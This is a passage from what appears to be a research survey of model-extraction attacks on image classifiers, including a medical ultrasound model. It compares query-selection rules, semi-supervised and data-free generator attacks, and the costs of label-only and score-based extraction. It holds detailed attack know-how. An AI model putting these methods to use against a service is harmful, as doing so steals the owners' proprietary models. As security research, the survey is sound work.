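- Distance to the boundary: use a method called DeepFool to estimate the smallest alteration that would change the surrogate's label, and pick the pictures that need the least alteration. The attacker then sends the original pictures, not the altered ones.
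- Distance and variety: make a shortlist by distance, then pick the most varied pictures from it.

The uncertainty and distance rules produce boundary queries that are ordinary photographs.

The table shows fidelity with 10,000 and 30,000 labels. The attacker chose from 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and the targets classified CIFAR-10 pictures or Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 10,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | Clothing, 10,000 | Clothing, 30,000 |
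|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8% | 76.8% | 62.4% | 71.6% |
| Uncertainty | 63.4% | 76.8% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| Variety | 64.2% | 78.3% | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| Distance | 62.5% | 77.0% | 67.6% | 81.2% |
| Distance and variety | 61.5% | 78.4% | 73.5% | 83.4% |

The best rule beat random choice by about 11 points on clothing but by less than two on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, contains many animals and vehicles, but it has few pictures that resemble small grey images of clothes, so a random sample may leave some clothing classes with very few examples. Across four data sets and five budgets, the uncertainty rule did worse than random choice in 6 of 20 cases.

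Replacing noise with photographs improved fidelity far more than any selection rule did. With 100,000 random-noise inputs, fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 10.6%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The target classified most of the noise as frogs, so the surrogate's training data had few examples labeled as anything else.

### Gains on generated pictures

Oliynyk and colleagues used a faster version of the distance-and-variety rule on 45,000 pictures from an image generator. In each round, they used DeepFool to shortlist twice as many pictures as the attacker would send, then k-center to pick half of them. The surrogate was a ResNet-18. The table shows the percentage-point change in fidelity compared with random choice.

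| Target | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | −1.8 | −0.2 | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | +1.9 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +2.6 |
| ResNet-34, with ImageNet | +1.1 | −2.2 | +5.0 | +4.5 |

At 10,000 queries, active learning helped with all three targets. On both ResNet-34s, 10,000 chosen pictures gave slightly higher fidelity than all 45,000 (78.6% against 77.3%, and 75.6% against 74.0%). At 20,000 queries, the attacker sends almost half of the collection, so the chosen pictures overlap more with a random sample and there is less to gain from choosing them.

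The exact gains are uncertain. For the ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, random selection gave lower fidelity at 20,000 queries than at 5,000, so results seem to vary by a few points for reasons other than the number of queries. Part of the gain at 10,000 queries may therefore be due to chance, but probably not all of it, because there was a gain on all three targets.

The attacker could also misjudge how good the copy was. With 45,000 generated pictures and the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the surrogate agreed with the target on 93% of the attacker's own test pictures but on only 77% of real ones. With CINIC-10, the attacker would have underestimated fidelity, measuring 78% when it was 90% on the target's kind of pictures. An attacker who stops once the measured fidelity is high enough may therefore stop too early with easy pictures and too late with hard ones.

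### How a poor surrogate wastes queries

The mixed results at 1,000 and 5,000 queries are probably due to the small number of seed pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with so few seeds, the surrogate can't yet reliably identify the most valuable pictures.

Suppose pictures lie on a line from 0, clearly a cat, to 1, clearly a dog, and the target's label changes at 0.70. The attacker has four seeds, three cats at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a dog at 0.8. The surrogate's boundary is halfway between the closest cat and dog, at 0.55. The attacker queries the 50 pictures nearest to that point, which all lie between 0.53 and 0.57, and the target labels every one a cat. The attacker now knows that the true boundary lies between 0.57 and 0.80, but could have learned this by querying only the picture at 0.57. Querying 50 random pictures instead would have narrowed the interval to a width of about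 0.04.

The next batch would do much better, because the surrogate's new boundary is at about 0.685. The attacker therefore needs either enough seeds for a good first guess or enough rounds to correct a bad one, and a small budget limits both. With real pictures, the attacker must also locate boundaries between many pairs of classes, and a batch of similar pictures may help locate only one of those boundaries.

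The uncertainty rule has two other problems. The surrogate can assign high confidence to wrong labels for a kind of picture missing from its seeds, and the rule then ranks those pictures last. The rule may also rank pictures highly when they belong to none of the target's classes. If the surrogate gives similar probabilities to "ship" and "truck" for a picture of a guitar, the target's output probably won't help it distinguish real ships from trucks.

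Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) found a large loss of this kind in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, which tested the rules on ordinary pictures as well as scans. With 5,000 labels, fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 66.7% when pictures were chosen at random, 68.7% when chosen for variety and 48.2% when chosen for uncertainty. Choosing for variety is safer because it keeps the attacker from filling a whole batch with near-identical pictures.

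Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, also attribute poor query choices to weak early surrogates. They train five different networks and query the pictures on which the networks disagree most, much like the committees that Freund and colleagues used to pick queries. With 30,000 ImageNet pictures, a majority vote of the five networks reached 83.8% fidelity on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9% for a single ResNet-34 trained on random pictures.

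However, most of this gain seems to come from the additional networks, not the choice of queries. On its own, the ResNet-34 reached only 75.3%, slightly less than with randomly chosen queries, while the best of the five networks, an EfficientNet, reached 87.1%. On three harder data sets, the ResNet-34 did gain one to two points over random choice.

### How much the attacker already knows

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* separates the attacker's knowledge of the data from the choice of queries and identifies that knowledge as the main factor in such results. In the main experiment, the attacker had a random share of the target's training pictures and received full scores from the target, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy. The researchers measured the surrogate's accuracy rather than its fidelity.

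The surrogate reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the training data (5,000 pictures) and 92.09% with 50% (25,000 pictures). In further tests, the attacker filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with noise or photographs from other collections, or used a generator with a budget of 20 million queries. The additional queries improved performance by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of it.

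Pictures outside the set the attacker cares about help only if the target's answers to them reveal something about that set. If the decision boundary is a single straight line, any two points on it are enough to determine all of it. But if the boundary changes direction outside the region that matters, points outside reveal little about the part inside. An attacker who doesn't know where that region is must then map the whole boundary.

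The researchers tested this idea by changing the target's answers to pictures outside its training distribution. When the target's top score for a picture fell below a threshold, a second module returned false scores. To choose them, it found which group of training pictures the query most resembled and swapped that group's class for another. The false scores had the same statistical pattern as real ones, and similar pictures usually got the same wrong class, so the attacker couldn't easily tell which scores were false.

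With this change, the additional queries lost most of their value. The surrogate's accuracy fell towards the level reached by an attacker who used only training pictures, and sometimes below it. The surrogate also learned some of the false boundaries.

This is good evidence that attackers depend on informative answers to unfamiliar pictures. But ordinary classifiers give such answers, as the ImageNet attacks on CIFAR-10 targets show. The false answers would also hurt honest customers, because the threshold can't cleanly separate unfamiliar pictures from genuine ones. At a threshold of 75%, 7.4% of genuine test pictures got false answers, and the target's accuracy fell to 91.4%. At 95%, 40.5% got false answers and accuracy fell to 60.4%. The researchers present the module as a measuring tool, not a defence.

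### Do the pictures matter more than the choice?

Oliynyk and colleagues varied the pictures and the choice of queries separately, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows fidelity after 10,000 queries, with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch as the target and a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The third column gives their reported result for attacks with optimised queries. They tried active learning, adding pictures altered to cross the surrogate's boundary, and a combination of both.

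| Pictures | Random choice | Optimised queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 91.0% | 91.9% | 0.9 points |
| Similar (CINIC-10) | 84.7% | 86.0% | 1.3 points |
| Generated | 73.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 points |

Replacing generated pictures with original ones raises fidelity by almost 18 points, while better query selection adds one to five. The claim therefore holds for this target and for attackers who want a copy that behaves like the target on ordinary pictures. Query selection helps most when the pictures are poor, perhaps because a generator produces repeats that a selection rule can skip.

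The claim does not extend to attackers who want to fool the target. In Juuti and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, the method of generating queries greatly affected how well targeted adversarial examples transferred from the copy to the target.

### What the labels cost

If an attacker already has the right pictures, the target mainly saves the cost of labelling them. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* compares that cost with the price of queries. At $0.04 per picture on Amazon's labelling service, labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures cost $2,400. The comparison treats the pictures themselves as free. A generator-based attack with 20 million queries therefore saves money only if each query costs less than

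$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012

An attack with 3,000 real pictures breaks even at $0.80 per query.

Amazon once charged $0.0001 per prediction, so 20 million queries would have cost $2,000, just below the limit. Image recognition usually costs more. Oliynyk and colleagues put the price at about $0.001 per query in 2023, with discounts after the first million. Without the discounts, 20 million queries would cost $20,000, more than eight times as much as human labels.

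Extraction can save money for an attacker who has real pictures. At $0.001 per query, 45,000 labels cost $45, while human labelers would charge $1,800. The study's argument that extraction may not save money therefore applies mostly to attacks with millions of queries or to services with high prices. The comparison leaves out the cost of training and of finding a good architecture, which the owner and the attacker may both have to pay.

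### Unlabelled pictures in place of queries

An attacker can also learn from pictures without sending them to the target, by using semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method in which the surrogate classifies several altered copies of an unlabelled picture, then trains on the average of its predictions as a provisional label.

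The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy. The attacker had all 50,000 of its training pictures, but could query the classifier on only some of them.

| Queries | Fidelity, labelled pictures only | Fidelity, with MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

With 250 queries, or 25 per class on average, MixMatch did better than ordinary training did with 4,000. It reduced the number of queries needed far more than active learning did in these experiments. MixMatch also did better on photographs of house numbers, where it reached 96.4% fidelity with 250 queries, compared with 94.7% for ordinary training with 4,000. But the attacker needs thousands of pictures of exactly the right kind, which supports the argument that the data matter most.

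The gain was smaller on a harder task. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier with 193 million parameters that sorted pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its owner had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and queried the classifier with 10% of them. The surrogate also learned to recognise whether a picture was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This training requires no labels, but teaches the surrogate to recognise shapes.

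For the larger of two surrogates, the rotation exercise raised top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose true class is among the model's five most likely classes, from 84.8% to 86.2%. Querying all 1.3 million pictures without the exercise gave 94.3%, so in this case unlabelled pictures were a poor substitute for queries.

The Instagram classifier gave the attacker more than inexpensive labels. With the rotation exercise, the best surrogate had an ordinary accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for a model trained on ImageNet's own labels. The classifier had been trained on far more pictures than the attacker had, and the surrogate gained a little of that knowledge from the classifier's scores.

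### Pretrained surrogates

A network already trained on other pictures needs fewer labels to learn a new task. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch reached 51.0% fidelity with 1,000 original pictures, while a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.7%. With 45,000 pictures, the two reached 91.4% and 93.5%, respectively. The architectures also differ, but the narrowing gap suggests that pretraining helps an attacker most when the query budget is small.

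Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested much larger pretrained networks, known as foundation models. Their main surrogate was ViT-L/16, a Vision Transformer with 303 million parameters, pretrained on 14 million pictures. The attacker queried the target classifier with 5,000 random ImageNet pictures, received only labels and trained only the surrogate's last layer.

The surrogate reached 94.28% fidelity on a CIFAR-10 target that was also based on ViT-L/16, but only 73.20% on one based on ResNet-18. Raj and Varma conclude that classifiers based on foundation models are easier to copy. However, the targets also differed in accuracy. The owner had trained only their last layers, which resulted in 97.6% accuracy for the ViT-L/16 target and 80.7% for the ResNet-18 target.

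When the owner trained all the layers, the ResNet-18 target became 96.5% accurate, and the surrogate's fidelity rose to 90.9%, almost the same as the 91.1% for a target based on the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, most of the difference in fidelity therefore seems to come from the target's accuracy. On indoor scenes, fidelity was still 13 points higher for the ViT-B/16 target than for the ResNet-18 one, but the ViT-B/16 target was also about 11 points more accurate.

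Training only the last layer of a public network creates an additional risk, because an attacker who starts from the same network already knows every other layer. For ViT-L/16 and ten classes, the last layer turns 1,024 features into ten scores, so it has 10,250 parameters. It is a softmax model like the ones Tramèr and colleagues extracted, and in principle 1,025 queries that return exact scores would be enough to copy it. The attacker would have to know which network the owner used and how the service prepares its pictures.

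Larger surrogates usually did better. For a ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, a surrogate based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, reached 77.1% fidelity, compared with 64.5% for a ResNet-34. For a ViT-B/16 target on indoor scenes, a ViT-L/16 surrogate reached 46.8%, compared with 25.4% for the ResNet-34. When the target was a small network, however, the ResNet-34 sometimes did as well as the larger surrogates on indoor scenes and on a dataset of 256 object categories.

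### Copying a medical classifier with 5,000 labels

Labels for medical scans are expensive because they require a doctor's time, so copying a medical classifier can save much more than copying one that recognises objects in ordinary photos. Raj and colleagues attacked a model that looks for gallbladder cancer in ultrasound scans. Its owners had developed it with 1,255 scans from 218 patients. The attacker had none of these scans but had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, and queried the target for labels on 5,000 of the frames.

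That budget is small in absolute terms, but it is about four queries for every scan in the owner's collection. The attacker doesn't have to pay doctors to label the frames, but needs more labels than the owner did.

In this attack, called QueryWise, the attacker first trains an ordinary surrogate, the anchor, on the labelled frames, then trains a second network, the student, on both labelled and unlabelled frames. On unlabelled frames, the student learns to match the scores of both the anchor and a running average of its own earlier versions. The attacker leaves out unlabelled frames on which the anchor's top score is 95% or less, because the anchor's provisional labels for them are more likely to be wrong.

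The table shows the results for gallbladder scans. ResNet-50 and DeiT, a Vision Transformer, are two choices of surrogate architecture.

| Surrogate and method | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random frames | 66.4% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, random frames, QueryWise | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, varied frames | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50, varied frames, QueryWise | 73.0% | 80.3% |
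| DeiT, random frames | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| DeiT, random frames, QueryWise | 77.0% | 77.0% |

Even the best copy was much less accurate than the target, which scored 90.2%. Raj and colleagues stress that the DeiT surrogate was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%. It detected 90% of cancers, while the radiologists detected 71% and 73%. But it also raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 76% of patients without cancer, compared with 87% and 81% for the radiologists. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only 122 scans. If so, the surrogate's seven-point lead over the better radiologist amounts to about nine scans.

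QueryWise also worked on ordinary pictures. With 5,000 randomly chosen pictures as queries on CIFAR-10, it raised fidelity from 66.7% to 73.6%. Choosing varied pictures without QueryWise gave 68.7%, and doing both gave 74.8%. Unlabelled pictures therefore raised fidelity more than a better choice of queries did, even though they came from a different collection than the target's training data.

QueryWise did not reliably help on lung scans. The target distinguished COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs with 89.9% accuracy, and the attacker had 13,032 public scans. QueryWise raised fidelity only from 70.6% to 71.2%, and accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.9%. The copy correctly identified 33% of COVID-19 cases, compared with 40% for a copy trained the ordinary way on the same labels and 83% for the target.

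## Copying an image classifier without any pictures

The attackers who copied medical classifiers had none of the owners' scans, but had thousands of public ones. An attacker with no pictures could send random noise, which failed on CIFAR-10 but works better on easier tasks. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used noise to reach over 84% accuracy on photographs of house numbers. For harder tasks, they proposed DFME, an attack in which a second network generates the queries. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) developed a very similar attack around the same time.

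### A contest between two networks

The second network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The attacker sends this picture to the target f and compares the answer with that of the surrogate g. A loss L measures how far apart the two answers are. The surrogate learns to make the average loss small, and the generator learns to make it large:

- surrogate: minimise the average over z of L(f(G(z)), g(G(z)))
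- generator: maximise the average over z of L(f(G(z)), g(G(z)))

The attacker alternates between training the generator and training the surrogate. Once the surrogate matches the target on one kind of picture, the generator has to produce another kind on which the two classifiers still differ.

Many of these pictures should lie near a decision boundary, because the two models' labels differ only between the surrogate's boundary and the target's. But the loss compares scores, which can also differ far from any boundary, so disagreement queries are not always boundary queries. If the target gives "cat" a probability of 99.9% and the surrogate gives it 90%, their labels match, but the loss may be large.

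MAZE measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the scores, while DFME adds up the differences between the logits:

L = Σᵢ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / gᵢ) for MAZE, and L = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ| for DFME

Here v and s are the logits of the target and the surrogate. When the two models nearly agree, halving the difference between their logits cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so the generator soon has little signal to learn from. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, DFME reached 88.1% accuracy with its own loss and 76.7% with the divergence.

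Most services return scores, not logits, so DFME estimates the logits by taking the logarithm of each score and subtracting the average of those logarithms. This works because the logits of the tested networks average almost exactly zero. Without the subtraction, the copy's accuracy was 73.2%.

### Where the queries go

To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss for each pixel. Part of this gradient depends on the target's hidden weights. Both attacks estimate it by changing the picture a little in m random directions u and querying the target again each time:

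gradient ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

The step ε is 0.001, and d is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Each picture that trains the generator requires 1 + m queries, while a picture that trains the surrogate requires one. The attacker can calculate without querying the target how the generator's millions of parameters affect the pixels.

In each round, both attacks train the generator on one batch of pictures and the surrogate on five. DFME uses one random direction, and MAZE uses ten.

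| Queries in one round | DFME | MAZE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per batch | 256 | 128 |
| Generator, original pictures | 256 | 128 |
| Generator, changed pictures | 256 | 1,280 |
| Surrogate, five batches | 1,280 | 640 |
| Total | 1,792 | 2,048 |
| Share that trains the surrogate | 71% | 31% |

A budget of 20 million queries pays for about 11,160 rounds of DFME.

When DFME uses only one random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions, its gradient estimate is on average more than 89 degrees from the true gradient. The estimate still points towards a larger loss, which seems to be enough for the attack to work. When Truong and colleagues randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%. DFME needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction and 20 million with ten.

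MAZE did better with ten directions than with fewer on CIFAR-10, so the best number of directions depends on the rest of the attack. Kariyappa and colleagues also gave their generator the target's exact gradient, which no real attacker would have. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.8% at budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries and made almost no difference at 30 million. Poor gradient estimates are therefore not the main reason these attacks need so many queries.

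MAZE reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries. But when Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 20 million, they got 45.6%. They also warn that their own budgets leave out the queries an attacker would need to find good training settings.

### Why hard labels break the estimate

Suppose changing a picture by a step of 0.001 raises the target's score for "cat" from 0.7000 to 0.7003. The estimated slope is then 0.0003 / 0.001 = 0.3. If the service returns only labels, both answers are "cat", and the attacker learns nothing about the slope from the second query. The label changes only if the picture is within that step of the boundary, and then the estimated slope is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues adapted DFME to labels in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), and the method's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 68.4%.

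Later attacks train the generator using only networks the attacker owns, so it needs no queries. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, introduced one called DFMS. Its generator has two objectives. One is to make pictures that a further network can't tell apart from 50,000 computer drawings of random triangles, rectangles and ellipses. The other is to spread the pictures evenly over the classes, by minimising

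Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

where αⱼ is the surrogate's average score for class j in a batch. With ten classes, this sum is −2.3 if all classes are equally common and 0 if every picture belongs to the same class. In one test, this second objective raised accuracy by six percentage points. DFMS reached 84.5% accuracy with 8 million labels. An earlier label-only method had used 4 billion queries to reach 50% on a similar target.

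### Disagreement between two surrogates

DFMS does not look for pictures on which the surrogate is wrong. Beetham and colleagues do this without extra queries by training two surrogates, g₁ and g₂, from different random starting weights. The generator maximises the difference between them. By the triangle inequality,

|g₁ − g₂| ≤ |g₁ − f| + |g₂ − f|

If one surrogate gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and the other 0.3, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.3 or more, whatever the target's score is. The attacker then uses the target's answer to correct whichever is wrong. This is an old method called query by committee, except that the attacker creates the pictures instead of picking them from a collection. Its weakness is that the surrogates can agree on a wrong answer, and the generator is not rewarded for producing pictures on which they agree.

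*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) combines disagreement with DFMS's class-balancing objective and with replay, which trains the surrogates again on stored pictures and answers. The table compares published CIFAR-10 results. "Dual Students" is Beetham and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | Answers | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | scores | 30 million | 89.9% | 92.3% |
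| DFME | scores | 20 million | 88.1% | 95.5% |
| DFMS | scores | 20 million | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| DisGUIDE | scores | 20 million | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Dual Students | labels | 20 million | 78.7% | 95.5% |
| DFMS | labels | 8 million | 84.5% | 95.6% |
| DisGUIDE | labels | 8 million | 87.9% | 95.5% |

DisGUIDE also needed fewer queries to match its predecessors. It reached DFME's 88.1% accuracy after an average of 3.1 million queries when the target classifier returned scores, and DFMS's 84.5% after 4.0 million when the target returned labels.

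It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from disagreement. In the most direct test, Beetham and colleagues took a finished DFMS surrogate and trained it for another million queries alongside a second surrogate. With labels only, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.8% to 36.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They did not compare this with another million queries of ordinary DFMS training, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

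DisGUIDE's main results don't include a run without disagreement, but they do show that a much simpler step, turning one in eight generated pictures grey, raised its label-only accuracy from 85.5% to 87.9%. Without the grey pictures, its lead over DFMS was only one point, well within the 2.5-point margin of error.

Results on CIFAR-100 are further evidence that disagreement between two surrogates isn't enough by itself. When the target returned only labels, Dual Students reached 9.8% accuracy after 20 million queries, while DisGUIDE reached 58.7% after 10 million on a target with the same architecture. Both methods use disagreement, so most of the gap must come from DisGUIDE's other features. Beetham and colleagues point out that nothing in Dual Students spreads the confusing pictures over all the classes. The most certain benefit of using two surrogates is therefore that the attacker no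 longer needs queries to train the generator.

### Moving pictures to the surrogate's boundary

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately create boundary queries in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*. Their attack, DFHL-RS, targets a classifier trained to withstand small alterations to pictures, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to 82.6%. The attacker wants to copy both the classifier's accuracy and its robustness, or accuracy on pictures altered to fool it.

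1. The generator makes pictures that the surrogate assigns to a chosen class, with all classes equally common.
2. The attacker alters each picture in ten small steps, each time moving every pixel in the direction that increases the entropy of the surrogate's scores:

   x ← x + 0.03 · sign(gradient of H(g(x)))

3. The attacker queries the target for the label of the altered picture and trains the surrogate on it.

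The steps move the picture close to the surrogate's decision boundary. The attack runs for 300 epochs (stages of training), each with 500 batches of 256 pictures, for a total of 38.4 million queries. Yuan and colleagues then replaced the altered pictures with two other kinds and kept the rest of the attack the same.

| Queries | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy pictures | 77.9% | 39.5% |
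| Pictures moved towards equal scores for all classes | 74.2% | 34.4% |
| Pictures altered to fool the surrogate | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| Target, for comparison | 82.6% | 47.9% |

All three kinds of query lie near the surrogate's boundary, so this test shows that the choice among boundary queries matters but doesn't show whether they are better than other queries. Yuan and colleagues also tried unaltered generated pictures and got only 36.2%, but in that test they also changed how the surrogate learned.

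The paper attributes the gap between the first two rows to where the pictures end up. It says that pictures pushed towards equal scores gather where all the classes meet, while high-entropy pictures spread out along the boundaries. However, the two rules as written have the same goal. With K classes, the divergence between the surrogate's scores and equal scores is ln K − H, where H is the entropy of the surrogate's scores, so reducing the divergence always increases the entropy. A clearer difference is that the second method limits how far the attacker may alter each picture. In a smaller test with real pictures, adding this limit to the high-entropy method lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 48.9% and robustness from 19.0% to 15.9%.

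Small image alterations made with the surrogate fooled the target 24.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% for alterations made with a DFME surrogate and 31.3% for those made with full access to the target.

Another attack, IDEAL, by contrast saves queries by sending the generated pictures about which the surrogate is most confident, according to *CaBaGe* (2024). This may make sense early on, when a picture that the surrogate classifies with low confidence is more likely to be meaningless noise than a useful borderline case.

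### Knowing when to stop

An attacker without real pictures can't measure how accurate the surrogate is, and its accuracy can change suddenly. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) report in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* that the surrogate in one of their DisGUIDE runs was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million. They attribute these swings to the generator, which keeps changing the kind of pictures it makes, so the surrogate has to adapt to each new kind and may forget earlier ones.

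Their attack, MetaDFME, keeps a main generator that changes slowly. In each round, the attacker copies it, trains the copy for two steps to make the surrogates disagree, and uses the copy's pictures as queries. The main generator's parameters θ then move part of the way towards the copy's parameters θ′:

θ ← θ + η(θ′ − θ), where η sets how far they move

The main generator thus keeps the features that were useful in many rounds. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 during each quarter of a 10-million-label budget.

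| Queries so far | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 million | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| 2.5 to 5 million | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| 5 to 7.5 million | 73.4% | 81.5% |
| 7.5 to 10 million | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| Final surrogate | 81.8% | 85.2% |

MetaDFME's advantage is largest for an attacker who has to stop early.

In this comparison, DisGUIDE did worse with 10 million labels than its developers had reported for 8 million. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's inputs to the same range as the generator's pixel values, because a real attacker would rarely know that range. DFME also did far worse than in its original paper, reaching 59.1% with 30 million queries and full scores. Published accuracies for data-free attacks can therefore depend on set-up details that an attacker does not control.

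### Using an image generator trained elsewhere

The generators in all these attacks start with random weights and must learn to make useful pictures during the attack. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Stable Diffusion, a public program that makes pictures from written descriptions. For CIFAR-10, the attacker enters "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a truck" and so on, and shrinks the resulting 200,000 pictures to the right size. The attacker first trains the surrogate on these pictures without querying the target, using the class names in the descriptions as labels. The attacker then queries the target with some of the pictures and trains the surrogate further on the outputs.

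The table shows the results against a target with 93.9% accuracy that returned only labels.

| Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% |
| 5,000 | 81.5% |
| 10,000 | 84.2% |
| 200,000 | 87.9% |

With 5,000 labels, DisGUIDE reached only 12.6% accuracy in the same study. But the new attack's surrogate was already 80.6% accurate before the first query, so most of its advantage doesn't come from the target. The first 5,000 labels added less than a percentage point, while 5,000 queries that returned full scores raised accuracy to 88.8%. When Shi and colleagues left out the training on descriptions, the surrogate reached only 47.9% accuracy with 5,000 labels.

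On CIFAR-100, the target contributed more. The surrogate's accuracy was 45.5% without queries and 60.5% after 150,000 labels, compared with 79.9% for the target.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches for boundary queries with Stable Diffusion, which generates each picture from a list of numbers. The attacker uses the target's earlier answers to predict which lists will produce pictures with high-entropy scores, then queries a cluster of slight variations on the best candidate. When the target returned only labels, fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 41.5% after 2,000 queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000. The 10,000-query result is lower than the 73% that Oliynyk and colleagues got from randomly chosen generated pictures, though they attacked a different target.

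These results are weak evidence that searching near the boundary helps. The search needs the target's scores, because a single label always has an entropy of zero, and the paper doesn't explain how the search works when the target returns only labels. The paper also doesn't test an attacker who uses the same image generator but picks pictures at random.

Its comparison with DFME is also hard to reconcile with other studies. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% fidelity for DFME after 100,000 labels, whereas Beetham and colleagues measured 68.4% accuracy after 20 million.

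### Is this still an attack without data?

"Data-free" means only that the attacker doesn't need to collect any pictures. An attacker who uses Stable Diffusion still benefits from the huge number of real pictures that model learned from. Even DFMS's simple drawings are a borderline case, because a short program can produce them but Beetham and colleagues say they break the data-free condition.

A surrogate with 80.6% accuracy and a target with 93.9% must agree on at least 74.5% of test pictures, even if the attacker has never queried the target. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how much closer the queries brought the surrogate to this target. A fair test of a low query budget would subtract what the same image generator achieves with no queries. By that standard, 200,000 labels added 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

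An attacker who requests pictures by class name must also know the target's classes. Attacks that train their own generator need less information. Beetham and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 75.0% accuracy without setting the surrogates' number of classes in advance. They added a class whenever the target returned a new label.

Image generators have so far helped attackers copy classifiers of everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs, which are all common in public pictures. Neither of the two studies tested medical scans or other specialised images, which a general-purpose generator may reproduce poorly. Owners of such classifiers often keep their data private, and an attacker who cannot find or generate similar pictures may still need millions of queries.

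## The same attacks with scores hidden, cut short or altered

Attacks that use only labels usually produce worse surrogates than attacks that use scores, but published comparisons often also change the budget or the method. In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) varied only the type of output the target returned. Their attacker chose 10,000 ImageNet images by active learning and received either hard labels or full scores. The last column of the table comes from their other label-only runs, which used up to 120,000 images.

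| Target | Fidelity, labels | Fidelity, scores | Labels needed to match the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.8% | 98.6% | more than 120,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 77.3% | about 25,000 |
| Traffic signs | 72.7% | 86.9% | just over 30,000 |

The digits figure is the least certain, because fidelity hardly changes above 98% and a difference of less than a tenth of a point determines the figure.

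### What a score teaches the surrogate

Pal and colleagues believe that scores help because each answer then gives the surrogate a training signal for every class. With the usual loss, each picture pushes the surrogate's logit for a class up or down in proportion to

target's score for the class − surrogate's score for the class

Suppose the target gives a picture scores of 0.5 for "ship", 0.4 for "truck" and 0.1 for "cat". If the service returns only the label, the attacker has to train the surrogate on 1, 0 and 0, which pushes its score for "truck" towards zero even though the target scored "truck" almost as high as "ship". For an ordinary photograph of a ship, the target might give 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. Replacing these scores with 1, 0 and 0 changes each by at most 0.002, so training on the label has almost the same effect as training on the scores.

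Scores should therefore help most with pictures unlike the target's training data. The results of DFMS, a data-free attack, fit this. Sanyal and colleagues trained its generator to imitate either computer drawings or photographs from CIFAR-100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Pictures the generator imitates | Labels | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
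| Computer drawings | 84.5% | 91.2% | 6.7 points |
| Photographs from 10 classes | 85.5% | 90.9% | 5.4 points |
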